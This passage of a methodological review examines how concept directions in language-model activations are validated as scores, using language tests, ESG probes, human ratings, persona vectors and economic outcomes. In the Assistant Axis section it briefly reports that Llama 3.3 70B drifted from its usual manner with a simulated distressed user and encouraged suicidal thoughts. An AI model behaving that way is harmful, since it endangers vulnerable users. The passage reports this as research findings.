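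Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is several claims, none of which guarantees the others. The table lists four of them and what each implies for a score.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it implies for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Changing the concept adds roughly the same vector each time | Gives a writing direction, which may be a poor one to read with |
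| Decoding | Some vector recovers the concept through a dot product | Supports a projection score directly |
| Superposition | A representation is a sum of feature vectors with varying strengths | The strength is the quantity of interest, but projecting onto a feature's own vector recovers it only if the others don't interfere |
| Subspace | A concept occupies one or more dimensions | One projection may capture only part of the concept |

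Evidence for one claim is often mistaken for evidence for another because reading and writing directions are both stored as lists of the same length. A researcher can take the cosine between them, or use one in place of the other, without causing a software error. A well-known example of the subspace claim is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Projecting onto any single line through that circle gives the same score to points that mirror each other across the line, so the score can't tell all the days apart by their place in the cycle.

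## Tests on texts whose content is known in advance

A direction that should measure a concept in theory may fail to do so in a real model. The simplest check is to score texts whose content is already known. Language is a good first test because nobody disputes whether a passage is in French or Spanish.

### French and Spanish passages

Park and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 to compute a French–Spanish direction from 35 translation pairs. They then scored 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia. According to their theorem, French passages should score below zero and Spanish passages above zero, and they report this result. They also report that the male–female direction, which they used as a control, did not separate the two languages.

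This test is harder than it would be for a linear probe trained on the passages, because the passages were not translations of each other and a probe could use their differences in topic as well as language. The theorem also fixes the boundary in advance, whereas most classifiers fit theirs to labelled examples.

However, Park and colleagues show the results only as histograms. They give no accuracy figure and don't count the passages on the wrong side of zero, so readers can't compare the direction's accuracy with that of a simpler method. The task is also easy, since counting common words such as "les" and "los" would probably sort most of the passages.

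In this experiment, "the context expresses Spanish" means that the next word is Spanish. The main text of the paper describes passages of random length, but the appendix adds that each one stops just before a known word. Park and colleagues took translations from a bilingual dictionary, kept those that are single tokens in LLaMA-2, and looked for places in Wikipedia where these words occur. A French passage might stop just before "musique" and a Spanish one just before "música".

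That is the right criterion for the theorem, which is about the next word, but it isn't the same as the passage being in Spanish. If a French article quotes the title of a Spanish film, a passage cut halfway through the title is nearly all French, but its score should be positive because the next word is Spanish. Many passages cut at truly random points would stop before a date, a comma or a surname, where the next token reveals little about the language. The experiment left these out, so it doesn't show how well the scores separate the languages for such passages.

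The score reflects average log-odds even when the pairs are not parallel, so a French passage can score above zero only if LLaMA-2 assigns higher log-probability on average to the 35 Spanish words than to their French counterparts. A competent model will rarely do that in the middle of a French sentence. The result is therefore also fairly predictable, and it provides little evidence about whether the pairs share a direction.

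### Leaving out one pair at a time

Park and colleagues tested for a shared direction using the words themselves. For each pair of words in all 27 concepts, they computed the direction from the concept's other pairs and projected the difference between the two left-out words onto it, using the causal inner product. A positive result means that the second word scores higher than the first on a direction computed without either word. For example, "año" should score higher than "année" on a direction computed from the other 34 pairs.

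Without this precaution, even unrelated pairs would seem to agree. Suppose the differences of n pairs all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. Each difference has a cosine of 1/√n with the average of all n, because it is part of that average, but a cosine of zero with the average of the others. The value of 1/√n is 0.17 for 35 pairs and 0.5 for four pairs, the number for "he" and "his".

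The real pairs lined up better than the 100,000 random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The appendix is worded slightly more loosely and gives this relation as an example of the concepts that failed. These results, too, are histograms without a summary number.

The test detects a consistent difference without identifying it, because any difference that recurs across the real pairs is enough to outperform random pairs. In the common–rare pairs, for example, a recurring difference in strength would help a left-out pair line up just as a difference in frequency would.

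How the words are paired also makes little difference. The average difference equals the average of the second words minus the average of the first words, so matching Austria with Paris and France with Vienna would give the same direction. A mismatched pair would probably pass the test too, because every capital lies on the city side. The test can therefore support a score meant to separate capitals from countries, but passing it isn't evidence that the model links each country to its own capital. This may also explain why the relation of a thing to its colour ("ant" and "black") passed while that of a thing to its part ("bus" and "seats") failed. Colour words form a group separate from words for things, but words for parts don't.

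### Sentences from company reports

Most of the 27 concepts are grammatical, such as singular and plural, and have clear boundaries. Hazenoot and colleagues studied concepts with much vaguer boundaries. Their sentences came from a dataset that Schimanski and colleagues built in 2024 from company reports and news articles. It has 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance matters. Three experts judged whether each sentence was about the topic. All three agreed on 92% of the social sentences, 90% of the environmental ones and 87% of the governance ones.

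Hazenoot and colleagues used the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They obtained scores from the models' inner layers in two ways. The first used a linear probe for each layer and combined the layers with another linear classifier. The second used the Recursive Feature Machine, which trains a non-linear classifier and then extracts the directions along which its output changes most. They called these directions concept vectors, and scored a sentence by its cosine with either the first vector or each of the top five, averaged over layers.

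They compared these scores with each model's answer when asked directly whether the sentence was about the topic, and with several classifiers, one trained on the output of a separate embedding model and others on word counts. They also cite the accuracy of classifiers that Schimanski and colleagues had made by fine-tuning (further training) a whole language model for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, with ranges where the four models differ. The first row gives the accuracy of always answering "no".

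| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 67.1 | 59.8 | 73.1 |
| Share of words from a list of 16 terms | 77.1 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Weighted counts of all words and two-word phrases | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Model's own answer | 86.4–93.0 | 80.4–83.6 | 75.6–84.2 |
| First concept vector | 89.2–93.6 | 81.8–86.8 | 77.0–84.6 |
| Mean of five concept vectors | 84.4–94.0 | 76.8–83.4 | 80.2–84.0 |
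| Linear probe | 94.3–95.1 | 91.5–92.2 | 85.9–86.3 |
| Separate embedding model | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

The rows for the concept vectors and the models' own answers come from 500 test sentences, while the other trained methods had more training data and a larger test set. Hazenoot and colleagues also trained and tested the probe on the same sentences as the concept vectors, and it still beat the first vector for every model and topic, by 4.3 points on average.

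The probe's accuracy is good evidence that a linear score can detect these topics, but not that the score depends on anything beyond vocabulary. On governance, weighted word counts came within a point of the probe's accuracy. On the other two topics, the probe was clearly more accurate, so it must use information the counts don't capture, such as synonyms or context.

On the same test sentences, the probe beat the models' own answers by 6.1 points on average. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the inner layers contain information missing from the models' answers. But the probe was trained on 1,000 labelled sentences, from which it could learn how strictly the experts applied the labels, whereas the models had only a prompt. Gemma, for example, answered "yes" too often on governance, where only about half of its positive judgements were correct. A fairer comparison would first show the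 models some labelled examples.

The wording of the prompt also affected the inner scores. Before recording the vectors, Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence inside a prompt that asked, for example, whether the text discussed governance. Across seven wordings of the governance prompt, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the concept vectors and by 3 to 5 points for a probe on the last token. Prompts that defined governance gave higher accuracy than a bare sentence or a short question. At the last token the model is about to answer, so the direction may partly separate "yes" answers from "no" answers rather than texts about governance from texts on other topics.

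Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the experts' labels. A company's promise to be "economically, socially and environmentally conscious" scored as high as clear environmental sentences, but the experts had labeled it as not environmental. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest having new experts relabel such sentences before deciding whether the label or the score is wrong.

### Why separating two groups does not measure degree

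Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each text's score falls. A common alternative is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. The AUC needs no threshold, but the order of the scores within each group has no effect on it.

The table shows two invented scores for five sentences.

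| Sentence | Amount of environmental content | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both scores perfectly separate the sentences with environmental content from those without it, so both have an AUC of 1, and no test with yes-or-no labels could distinguish them. But score A also ranks the three environmental sentences by how much environmental content they have, while score B ranks them in reverse order.

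Score B is plausible. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels learns to estimate the probability of a "yes", which can differ from how much of the concept a text contains. A sentence that mentions carbon emissions once among several financial results is certainly environmental to some extent. A classifier may assign a lower probability to a vague sentence about caring for the planet, even if that sentence is about nothing else. Hazenoot and colleagues describe the concept-vector score both as how active a concept is and as how confident the model is.

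The French–Spanish scores have a similar problem. A passage with a higher score is more likely to continue in Spanish, but it doesn't necessarily contain more Spanish. A French article that has just begun a Spanish quotation could score higher than a Spanish article that has just begun a French quotation.

### Paragraphs with a known number of relevant sentences

Testing for degree requires texts that contain known amounts of a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues made such texts by joining labelled sentences into paragraphs of ten, with zero to ten of the sentences about the topic. They made 30 paragraphs for each count, or 330 per topic, and scored each paragraph as if it were one sentence. They then computed the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated.

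A probe on the average of all token vectors did best, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.93 across the models and topics. Correlations for the mean of five concept vectors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83. The table compares two models that did almost equally well with these concept vectors on single environmental sentences.

| Result for the mean of five concept vectors | Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|
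| AUC on single sentences | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| Correlation with the number of relevant sentences | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Same, without the paragraphs that had none or all ten | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Gemma's score separated environmental sentences from others slightly better than Qwen's, but it was almost useless for telling a paragraph with three environmental sentences from one with seven. A score that separates sentences well therefore doesn't necessarily measure how much of a text is about the concept.

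The prompt may be part of the reason. It asked Gemma whether the text contained environmental content, and the right answer is "yes" whether one sentence is relevant or ten. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-3-14B was asked a similar yes-or-no question and its scores kept rising.

The averaging probe's success is less impressive than its correlations suggest. Suppose the ten sentences in a paragraph are equally long and each keeps the vectors it would have on its own. Because the probe is linear and is applied to the paragraph's average vector, the paragraph's score is then the average of the ten sentence scores. If every relevant sentence scores +1 and every other sentence −1, a paragraph with seven relevant sentences scores 0.4 and one with eight scores 0.6. The score rises with the number of relevant sentences, even though the probe in this example can't tell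 a slightly environmental sentence from a strongly environmental one.

The correlation supports using an averaged score to estimate what share of a report is about a topic, but not ranking single sentences by how environmental they are. Real reports are also continuous texts, whereas the sentences in these paragraphs came from unrelated documents.

### The same sentence under different instructions

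Adding relevant sentences changes a text's words as well as its content. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) varied the concept while keeping the words the same. Lindsey told several of Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In some layers, the vectors of the sentence's tokens were closest to the concept's vector when the model was told to think about the concept, less close when it was told not to, and least close when it was given neither instruction.

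Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated this with 25 open-weight models, 50 sentences and ten concepts. To get the direction for "bread", they took the vector of the last token of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average vector for 99 unrelated words. They scaled this direction to length one, projected each token of the copied sentence onto it, and averaged the results. They discarded trials in which the model failed to copy the sentence closely enough.

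An instruction's effect is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores without an instruction. At the best layer, "think about" raised the average score by 14.0 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.8 in GPT-OSS 20B. Small values are weak evidence of an effect, because picking the best of many layers tends to give a positive result even when there is no effect.

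Here the experimenters know the instruction in advance, but not how the model will respond to it. A higher score is evidence that the direction measures the concept and that the model followed the instruction. If the score doesn't change, the direction may not measure the concept, or the model may not have followed the instruction.

The score may also rise just because the instruction mentions the concept, which the prompt without an instruction never does. Comparing "think about" with "do not think about" avoids this, because both name the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) made this comparison in a model that processes images as well as text, with "imagine" in place of "think about". In layers 37 to 61, the model's vectors were closer to the concept's direction under "imagine" than under its negation for 95 to 99% of the concepts. For an unrelated concept, the figure was 35 to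 59%, so the instruction did not simply raise every score.

### Direction and length

Lindsey used the cosine, while Kowalski and colleagues used the projection, which is the cosine times the length of the token's vector. The projection can therefore rise because the vector turns towards the concept direction or because it becomes longer. Kowalski and colleagues separated the two effects in Gemma 3 27B. With the instruction "think about", most of the rise in the projection came from the cosine. With "do not think about", the cosine in the later layers stayed higher than it was without an instruction, but the vectors became shorter, which brought the projection back close to its level without an instruction.

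For example, suppose that without an instruction a token's vector has length 100 and a cosine of 0.020 with the direction for bread, so its projection is 2. If adding "do not think about bread" changes the length to 80 and the cosine to 0.025, the projection is still 2. A test based on the cosine would detect a trace of bread, but one based on the projection would find no change.

Shortening a vector brings its projection onto every direction closer to zero by the same proportion, so this part of the change is not specific to bread. A projection at its usual level is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. Researchers who compare texts under different prompts should report the cosine and length as well as the projection.

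The average over a text also hides large differences between tokens. Kowalski and colleagues found that "think about" had the strongest effect on punctuation and words such as "the", rather than on nouns and verbs. They suggest that these tokens have more room for the concept because they carry little information of their own. If so, a text's average score could depend partly on how much punctuation it has.

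### Asking for more or less of a concept

Kowalski and colleagues also told the models to think about a concept at an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. For each sentence and concept, they computed the rank correlation between the requested intensity and the projection. At the best layer, the average correlation was 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.38 in GPT-OSS 20B. Asking the models to think "intensely" gave less consistent results across models than asking for a numbered intensity.

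This comes closer to testing degree than a yes-or-no label does, because the copied sentence stays the same while the requested intensity has four levels. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the steps, so scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 would give a perfect 1.00, as would 2, 3, 10 and 50. There is also no independent way to check that a model represents bread more strongly when told to think about it at intensity 4 than at intensity 3. A high correlation therefore shows that the score follows the number in the prompt, but not necessarily the strength of the concept.

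The correlation also doesn't show whether the scores for other concepts rise. In a separate experiment, Kowalski and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to think about one of 30 concepts while it factored polynomials. As the problems became harder, the instruction had a growing effect on the scores for the other 29 concepts. The researchers therefore subtracted the average change in those 29 scores. The remaining effect on the intended concept was positive but shrank slightly as the problems got harder, and for the hardest ones it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

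## Comparison with human ratings and judged behaviour

Human ratings can show whether a higher score means more of a concept, which yes-or-no labels can't do. If people rate tigers as more dangerous than dogs and dogs as more dangerous than hamsters, a danger score should rank the three animals in the same order.

### Animals by size, cities by cost

Grand, Blank and colleagues made this comparison for everyday objects in *Semantic Projection* (2018), the preprint of a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. They used GloVe, a word embedding with 300 numbers per word, learned from 42 billion tokens of web text. Each axis had three words at each end. The size axis, for example, was the average of the nine differences between "large", "big" and "huge" and "small", "little" and "tiny". The nine differences were far from parallel. Each was, on average, at 57 degrees to the mean of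 the other eight, but almost perpendicular to the axes for other features.

The objects came from nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most categories had 50 members. The 17 features included size, danger, intelligence, wealth, wetness and gender. Some features don't apply to some categories (first names have no temperature, for example), so Grand and colleagues kept only 56 combinations of a category and a feature. They chose some themselves and others by asking 50 people which features they would use to describe each category. For each combination, 25 people then rated every object on a slider from 0 to 100, labelled at each end with words from the axis. Grand and colleagues dropped four combinations on which raters hardly agreed at all, including the temperature of cities and the size of clothing,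 which left 52.

The table compares the scores with the average ratings. Its last column gives the percentage of object pairs that have the same order in both, which would be 50% by chance.

| Combination | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| First names by gender (highest correlation) | 0.94 | 87% |
| Median of all 52 | 0.47 | 65% |
| Professions by location | −0.12 | 45% |
| Cities by cost (lowest correlation) | −0.15 | 47% |

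The correlation was above 0.5 for 25 combinations, and both measures were statistically significant for 31. Gender and danger worked in every category Grand and colleagues tried them on, and size worked for animals and mythological creatures. Intelligence worked for some categories but not others, so success in one category is weak evidence of success in another.

The subtraction was essential. When Grand and colleagues projected the objects onto the average vector of "large", "big" and "huge" alone, and did the same for the other features, the median correlation fell to 0.18. When they used only the opposite end ("small", "little" and "tiny"), the median was zero.

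### Noisy ratings and extreme objects

Because ratings are noisy, even a perfect score would not correlate perfectly with them. To allow for this, Grand and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other people's and treated the result, a median of 0.76 across combinations, as an upper limit. The median correlation between scores and ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 relative to this limit.

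That correction is probably too generous. The limit describes how well one person agrees with the group, but the scores were compared with the average of about 25 people, which is much less noisy. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, an agreement of 0.76 implies that the group average correlates at about 0.99 with noise-free ratings. The corrected median would then be 0.48. The correction for the ordering of pairs has a similar problem. It raises the median from 65% to 90%, but it would also raise the result of guessing from 50% to about 68%.

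Agreement among the raters correlated only 0.22 with how well the scores worked across the 52 combinations, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the failures either.

A few extreme objects can be enough to produce a high correlation. A size score might place whales and mice correctly but be useless for the animals in between. Grand and colleagues therefore removed the ten objects with the most extreme ratings from each of the 31 successful combinations. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Agreement among the raters fell by a similar amount, from 0.80 to 0.66, as expected when the remaining objects are harder to tell apart. The scores still ordered these objects better than chance, which is good evidence that they measure the degree of a property.

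The correlation of 0.94 for first names is weaker evidence that the projection measures degree than it looks. The list had 20 male names, 20 female names and 10 unisex ones. If people rated these as −1, +1 and 0, a score that gave every name either −1 or +1, and split the unisex names evenly, would still correlate with the ratings at 0.89.

### Adjusting a direction with ratings

Where opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" give a poor direction, ratings might improve it. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, look for a direction f along which the words' positions follow their ratings in a straight line. If wᵢ is the vector of word i and yᵢ its average rating, they minimise

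J = Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²,

where c and b are constants that convert the rating scale into the scale of the scores.

Ratings alone are not enough to determine f. A typical category supplies about 40 words for training, while f has 300 coordinates in GloVe, so some direction will usually match any set of ratings exactly. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words, which still gave a perfect fit. (If c and b are free to vary, setting f, c and b to zero also gives a perfect fit.)

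They therefore brought back the seed words, the opposites that define the original direction. They added these to the training words with invented ratings, slightly beyond the most extreme human ones. They also added a penalty for moving away from the seed direction d:

α J + (1 − α) (1 − cos(d, f)).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the ratings count against the seeds. Low values worked well.

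Erk and Apidianaki tested the method on Grand and colleagues' ratings and on two further sets of ratings, one of 1,274 words for formality and one of 1,160 words for complexity. They fitted each direction on four fifths of the words and tested it on the rest. Their main measure is the percentage of word pairs placed in the right order, counting only pairs with at least one unseen word. They also report the mean squared error of the predicted ratings. Besides GloVe, they used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, for which they averaged each word's vectors over many sentences.

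| Words and vectors | Seeds only | Ratings only | Both | Squared error with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GloVe | 64% | 54% | 80% | 0.7 |
| Objects, BERT | 64% | 51% | 71% | 2.0 |
| Objects, RoBERTa | 57% | 51% | 69% | 1.9 |
| Complexity, GloVe | 74% | 59% | 72% | 1.2 |
| Formality, GloVe | 73% | 53% | 69% | 1.6 |

Ordering the words by frequency alone gave 58% for objects, 65% for complexity and 63% for formality.

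For objects, the gains were largest where the seed direction had done worst, averaging 27.3 points in the worst fifth of the combinations and 1.7 points in the best fifth. With GloVe, scores rose from 48% to 79% for animals by intelligence and from 46% to 83% for US states by cost, but stayed at 87% for first names by gender. In one test with 13 animals, the seed direction ranked the ant third largest, behind the whale and the mammoth. The adjusted direction placed it between the hamster and the crow.

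But the measure favours directions fitted to ratings. Suppose such a direction ranks all the training words correctly but carries no information about unseen words and places them all in the middle. An unseen word that belongs at the 80th percentile is then correctly placed relative to the bottom half and the top fifth of the training words, which together make up 70%. The average over all percentiles is 75%. The seed direction has no such advantage because it doesn't use the training ratings.

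The squared error is a better guide. The ratings have a variance of one, so predicting the average rating for every word gives an error of about 1. The adjusted GloVe direction has an error of 0.7 for objects, a moderate improvement. With BERT and RoBERTa the error is about 2, so it is unclear whether anything learned from the ratings carried over to unseen words. Erk and Apidianaki report errors above 1,000 for the seed directions on objects, after converting their scores to ratings by linear regression. An ordinary regression on uninformative scores would predict close to the average and have an error near 1, so the conversion probably caused most of the reported error.

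Like a linear probe, an adjusted direction can pick up concepts other than the intended one. If expensive states tend to be coastal, a direction fitted to ratings of cost can reflect words' associations with the coast, and a test on unseen states would not reveal this. Erk and Apidianaki fitted a separate direction for each category, so their direction for dangerous animals may not work for dangerous sports.

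### Words rated between opposites

Two studies compared vectors from current language models, which are much more complex than GloVe, with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales like kind–cruel and soft–hard. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Both studies computed each axis from ten pairs of opposites. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) scored the fixed vectors through which tokens enter a model, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 family. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used vectors from inner layers of two Llama models, averaged over four prompts about each word, such as a request to define it.

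| | 2025, token vectors | 2026, inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation with ratings, lowest to highest scale | 0.3 to 0.7 | Above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Variation in scores explained by three components | 40–55% | Over 70% |

Every scale had a positive correlation, unlike in Grand and colleagues' experiment. But ordering the words in these studies is probably easier, because they don't all come from one category. They range from "army" and "thief" to "puppies" and "peace", so they differ from one another more than 50 cities do. In the 2026 study, the correlations were slightly higher for a model with 3 billion parameters than for one with 70 billion.

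### A broad factor of good and bad

The last row of the table raises a doubt about what these correlations show, because a word's scores on many scales rise and fall together. If the scales were unrelated, three components would explain only about a tenth of the variation. In both studies the most important component runs from bad to good, as Osgood found for human ratings in the 1950s.

Kozlowski and colleagues also found that many pairs of axes overlap in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, though many other pairs were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two axes tended to be higher when the survey ratings on the two scales were more positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.76 across pairs of scales. For example, if people who rate a word as soft also tend to rate it as kind, the softness and kindness axes tend to point the same way.

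A score could therefore agree with ratings of kindness without measuring kindness in particular. Suppose the standardised ratings are

kindness = 0.8 × goodness + 0.6 × (everything specific to kindness),

where the two parts are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. A score that measures only goodness then has a correlation of 0.8 with kindness. If ratings of beauty have the same form, it also correlates at 0.8 with beauty. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) calls agreement with another measure of the same concept convergent validity, and the question of whether a measure captures some other concept discriminant validity. High correlations with ratings support only the former.

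In their 2025 experiments, Kozlowski and colleagues also multiplied the token vectors by the inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix, which makes ordinary dot products behave like Park and colleagues' causal inner product. This lowered the average correlation with the ratings by about 20%. They argue that the overlaps between axes carry meaning and that removing them distorts the concepts. But the correlations could also have fallen because some of the original agreement came from goodness. In that case, removing the overlap would lower them even if the new scores measured each separate concept better.

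Which scores are better depends on their use. A researcher predicting how people perceive a word should keep the overlap, because people do associate softness with kindness. For a researcher testing whether a text is kind rather than just positive, the overlap is an error. Goodness is less likely to explain some of Grand and colleagues' successes, such as scoring animals by size, because large animals are not generally considered better or worse than small ones.

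### Trait directions in language models

Ratings of people and characters allow a similar comparison for whole texts. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. They computed each direction by having a language model write responses with and without the trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 385 pairs of opposite traits, such as joyful–miserable.

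The human ratings came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people had given 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters. The researchers then had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday situations in the role of characters known for one end of a trait, and planned up to 150 responses for each end. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response expressed the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only responses rated above 70 or below 30. The direction is the difference between the means of these two groups.

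In a check on 100 responses, two people chose the same end of the trait 76% of the time on average, and the judging model's choice matched a person's 73% of the time. The model was about as reliable as a person for sorting responses into two groups. But the middling responses were discarded, so the directions come only from clear cases, and it is unclear whether they order responses by degree.

Geng and colleagues first compared the traits with one another. For every pair of traits, they computed how strongly the human ratings correlate across 2,000 characters and how strongly the two directions correlate in the model. Across all pairs, these two measures correlated at 0.77. For example, if people who rate a character as brave also rate him as loyal, the directions for bravery and loyalty tend to be similar. The human results contain little noise, since random halves of the data gave almost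 identical results, with a correlation of 0.998.

Part of the agreement comes from the characters named in the prompts. A prompt might tell the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, who is known for being cunning. Geng and colleagues chose the characters with the most extreme ratings in the same quiz. Two traits that people attribute to the same characters can therefore share characters in their prompts, which makes their directions more alike. When Geng and colleagues removed the names, the correlation fell from 0.775 to 0.635 on the 220 traits that allowed a comparison, so most of the agreement remained.

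This result is about relations between directions, and it doesn't show that any text gets the right score. To test the scores, Geng and colleagues projected dialogue by 256 other characters onto the directions, and they report that the resulting profiles agree with the human ratings. This is a closer test of the measure, since the lines come from existing films and books. However, the people in the quiz knew the whole story, and the model may recognise a famous line and associate it with the character's reputation, so a cruel character's polite remark could score as cruel. Using lines by characters absent from the training corpus would avoid this.

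In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measure a broader contrast, between a chatbot's usual manner and the other roles it can play. They prompted three models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in each role. A judging model labelled every response as fully in the role, partly in it or not in it. The axis is the average vector of the usual responses minus the average vector of the fully played roles.

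Without using this subtraction, they also looked for the main way in which the role vectors differ. In all three models, this component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the roles' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. It pointed in a similar direction to the axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer.

Lu and colleagues report that a model's position on the axis predicts when it will slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour. In one conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the score moved further and further from the model's usual manner, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Such cases suggest that the score follows behaviour, but they also differ in topic from the conversations that keep a model in its usual manner, which are mostly about coding and other practical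 tasks. Asking every role the same questions keeps topic out of the axis, but a conversation's topic can still affect its score. One way to separate topic from behaviour would be to have people judge several replies to the same message and check whether the scores rank them in the same order.

### Checking scores against outcomes

Economists often lack ratings of their texts but have data on outcomes that a concept should affect. In *LLM-Measure*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) used such outcomes to validate projections in LLaMA-2-Chat 13B. To measure how strongly a text from the US central bank favours tight monetary policy, they gave the model 64 sample texts, each with two prompts, one asking what made the text sound hawkish (in favour of tight policy) and the other what made it sound dovish (in favour of loose policy). They subtracted the vectors for the two prompts and took the first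 principal component of the differences as the concept direction. They then scored each text with a neutral prompt that mentioned both sides.

Yang and colleagues took the odd step of standardising the 64 differences to a mean of zero before finding the component. If they did this for each coordinate, as their description suggests, they removed the average difference, which the usual method takes as the concept direction. The component would then reflect how the differences vary from text to text.

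They compared the scores with three outcomes. The table shows the change in each outcome, as estimated by their regressions, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure. "Earlier method" refers to a fine-tuned classifier in the first row, a word list in the second and a topic model in the third.

| Concept and outcome | Observations | Earlier method | Model's own rating | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
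| Hawkishness and ten-year bond yields | 62 | 0.252 | 0.159 | 0.382 |
| Innovation and research spending | 5,237 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Information overload and helpful votes for hotel reviews | 10,000 | −0.018 | 0.024 | −0.044 |

Yang and colleagues expected positive effects in the first two rows and a negative one in the third. The projection gave the expected sign in all three and the largest effect in two. It was also more stable than the model's own ratings when they reworded the definition of a complex review. Scores from the old and new wordings correlated at 0.958 for the projection and 0.539 for the ratings.

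But the effects differ in strength. The test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.54 between the projection and bond yields. With the control variables held constant, the correlations for innovation and overload are only about 0.14 and −0.06. These weak correlations are still statistically significant because there are thousands of observations.

A larger effect does not necessarily mean a better measure, because the size of the true effect is unknown. A score that detected software companies instead of innovation could predict research spending very well, and the regression controls only for company size. Bond yields are a particularly doubtful test. The 62 texts are press conferences held between 2011 and 2022, and yields change slowly, so any score that rises with talk of inflation might track yields whether or not the speaker favours tight policy. Economists' ratings of how hawkish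 each text is would test the measure more directly.

### Zero and unit

As these studies use them, ratings and outcomes don't establish what a score of zero means. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change their correlation with the ratings, and in a regression it changes only the intercept. Yang and colleagues read positive scores as hawkish and negative scores as dovish, but their regressions would give the same effects if they added a constant large enough to make every score positive.

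The unit of the score is also undetermined. Doubling every score doesn't change a correlation, and both rank correlations and the percentage of pairs in the right order ignore the size of the steps between scores. A correlation close to 1 would show that equal steps in the score correspond to roughly equal steps in the ratings, but a correlation of 0.47 is too weak to show this.

Human ratings have no fixed zero or unit either. Grand and colleagues standardised each person's ratings within a category, so zero is roughly the average object on that category's list. A whale and Texas can both get a rating of +2 for size because people compared the whale with other animals and Texas with other states.

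Erk and Apidianaki's constants convert scores into ratings with the formula (score − b) / c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes a rating of 2, or two standard deviations above the average. But they fitted the constants separately for each category, so a converted danger score of 2 means "far more dangerous than the average animal" for a tiger and "far more dangerous than the average sport" for boxing. To compare a tiger with boxing, people would have to rate animals and sports together on one scale.

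## Tests that separate the concept from its correlates

A score that agrees with human ratings may still track a correlate of the concept, as when a kindness score tracks goodness. To find out whether it does, researchers have to vary the concept and the correlate separately, or at least measure both.

### How an off-target concept leaks into a score

In the invented two-dimensional example, the direction (2, 0.5) points mainly along the first coordinate, gender, but tilts towards the second, social rank. Now add the word "monarch" at (2, 7). Its first coordinate equals the average of the four pair words, so it is neutral in gender, but its rank is very high. After centring, its vector is (0, 3.25), and its score is

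(2 × 0 + 0.5 × 3.25) / 2.06 = +0.79.

"Woman" scores only +0.55, so the measure puts a neutral word further to the female side than "woman".

If r is a unit vector for the off-target concept, moving a word one unit along r changes its score by u · r. In this example, one unit of rank changes the score by only 0.24, compared with 0.97 for one unit of gender. But "monarch" is 3.25 units above average in rank, while no word is more than one unit from average in gender. The error in the scores therefore depends both on how far u tilts toward r and on how much the scored words differ in the off-target concept.

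The usual correction removes the off-target part of the direction:

v′ = v − (v · r) r.

With r = (0, 1), this turns (2, 0.5) into (2, 0). The table gives the centred scores before and after.

| Word | Vector | Score with (2, 0.5) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2) | −1.39 | −1.00 |
| woman | (3, 2) | +0.55 | +1.00 |
| king | (1, 5) | −0.67 | −1.00 |
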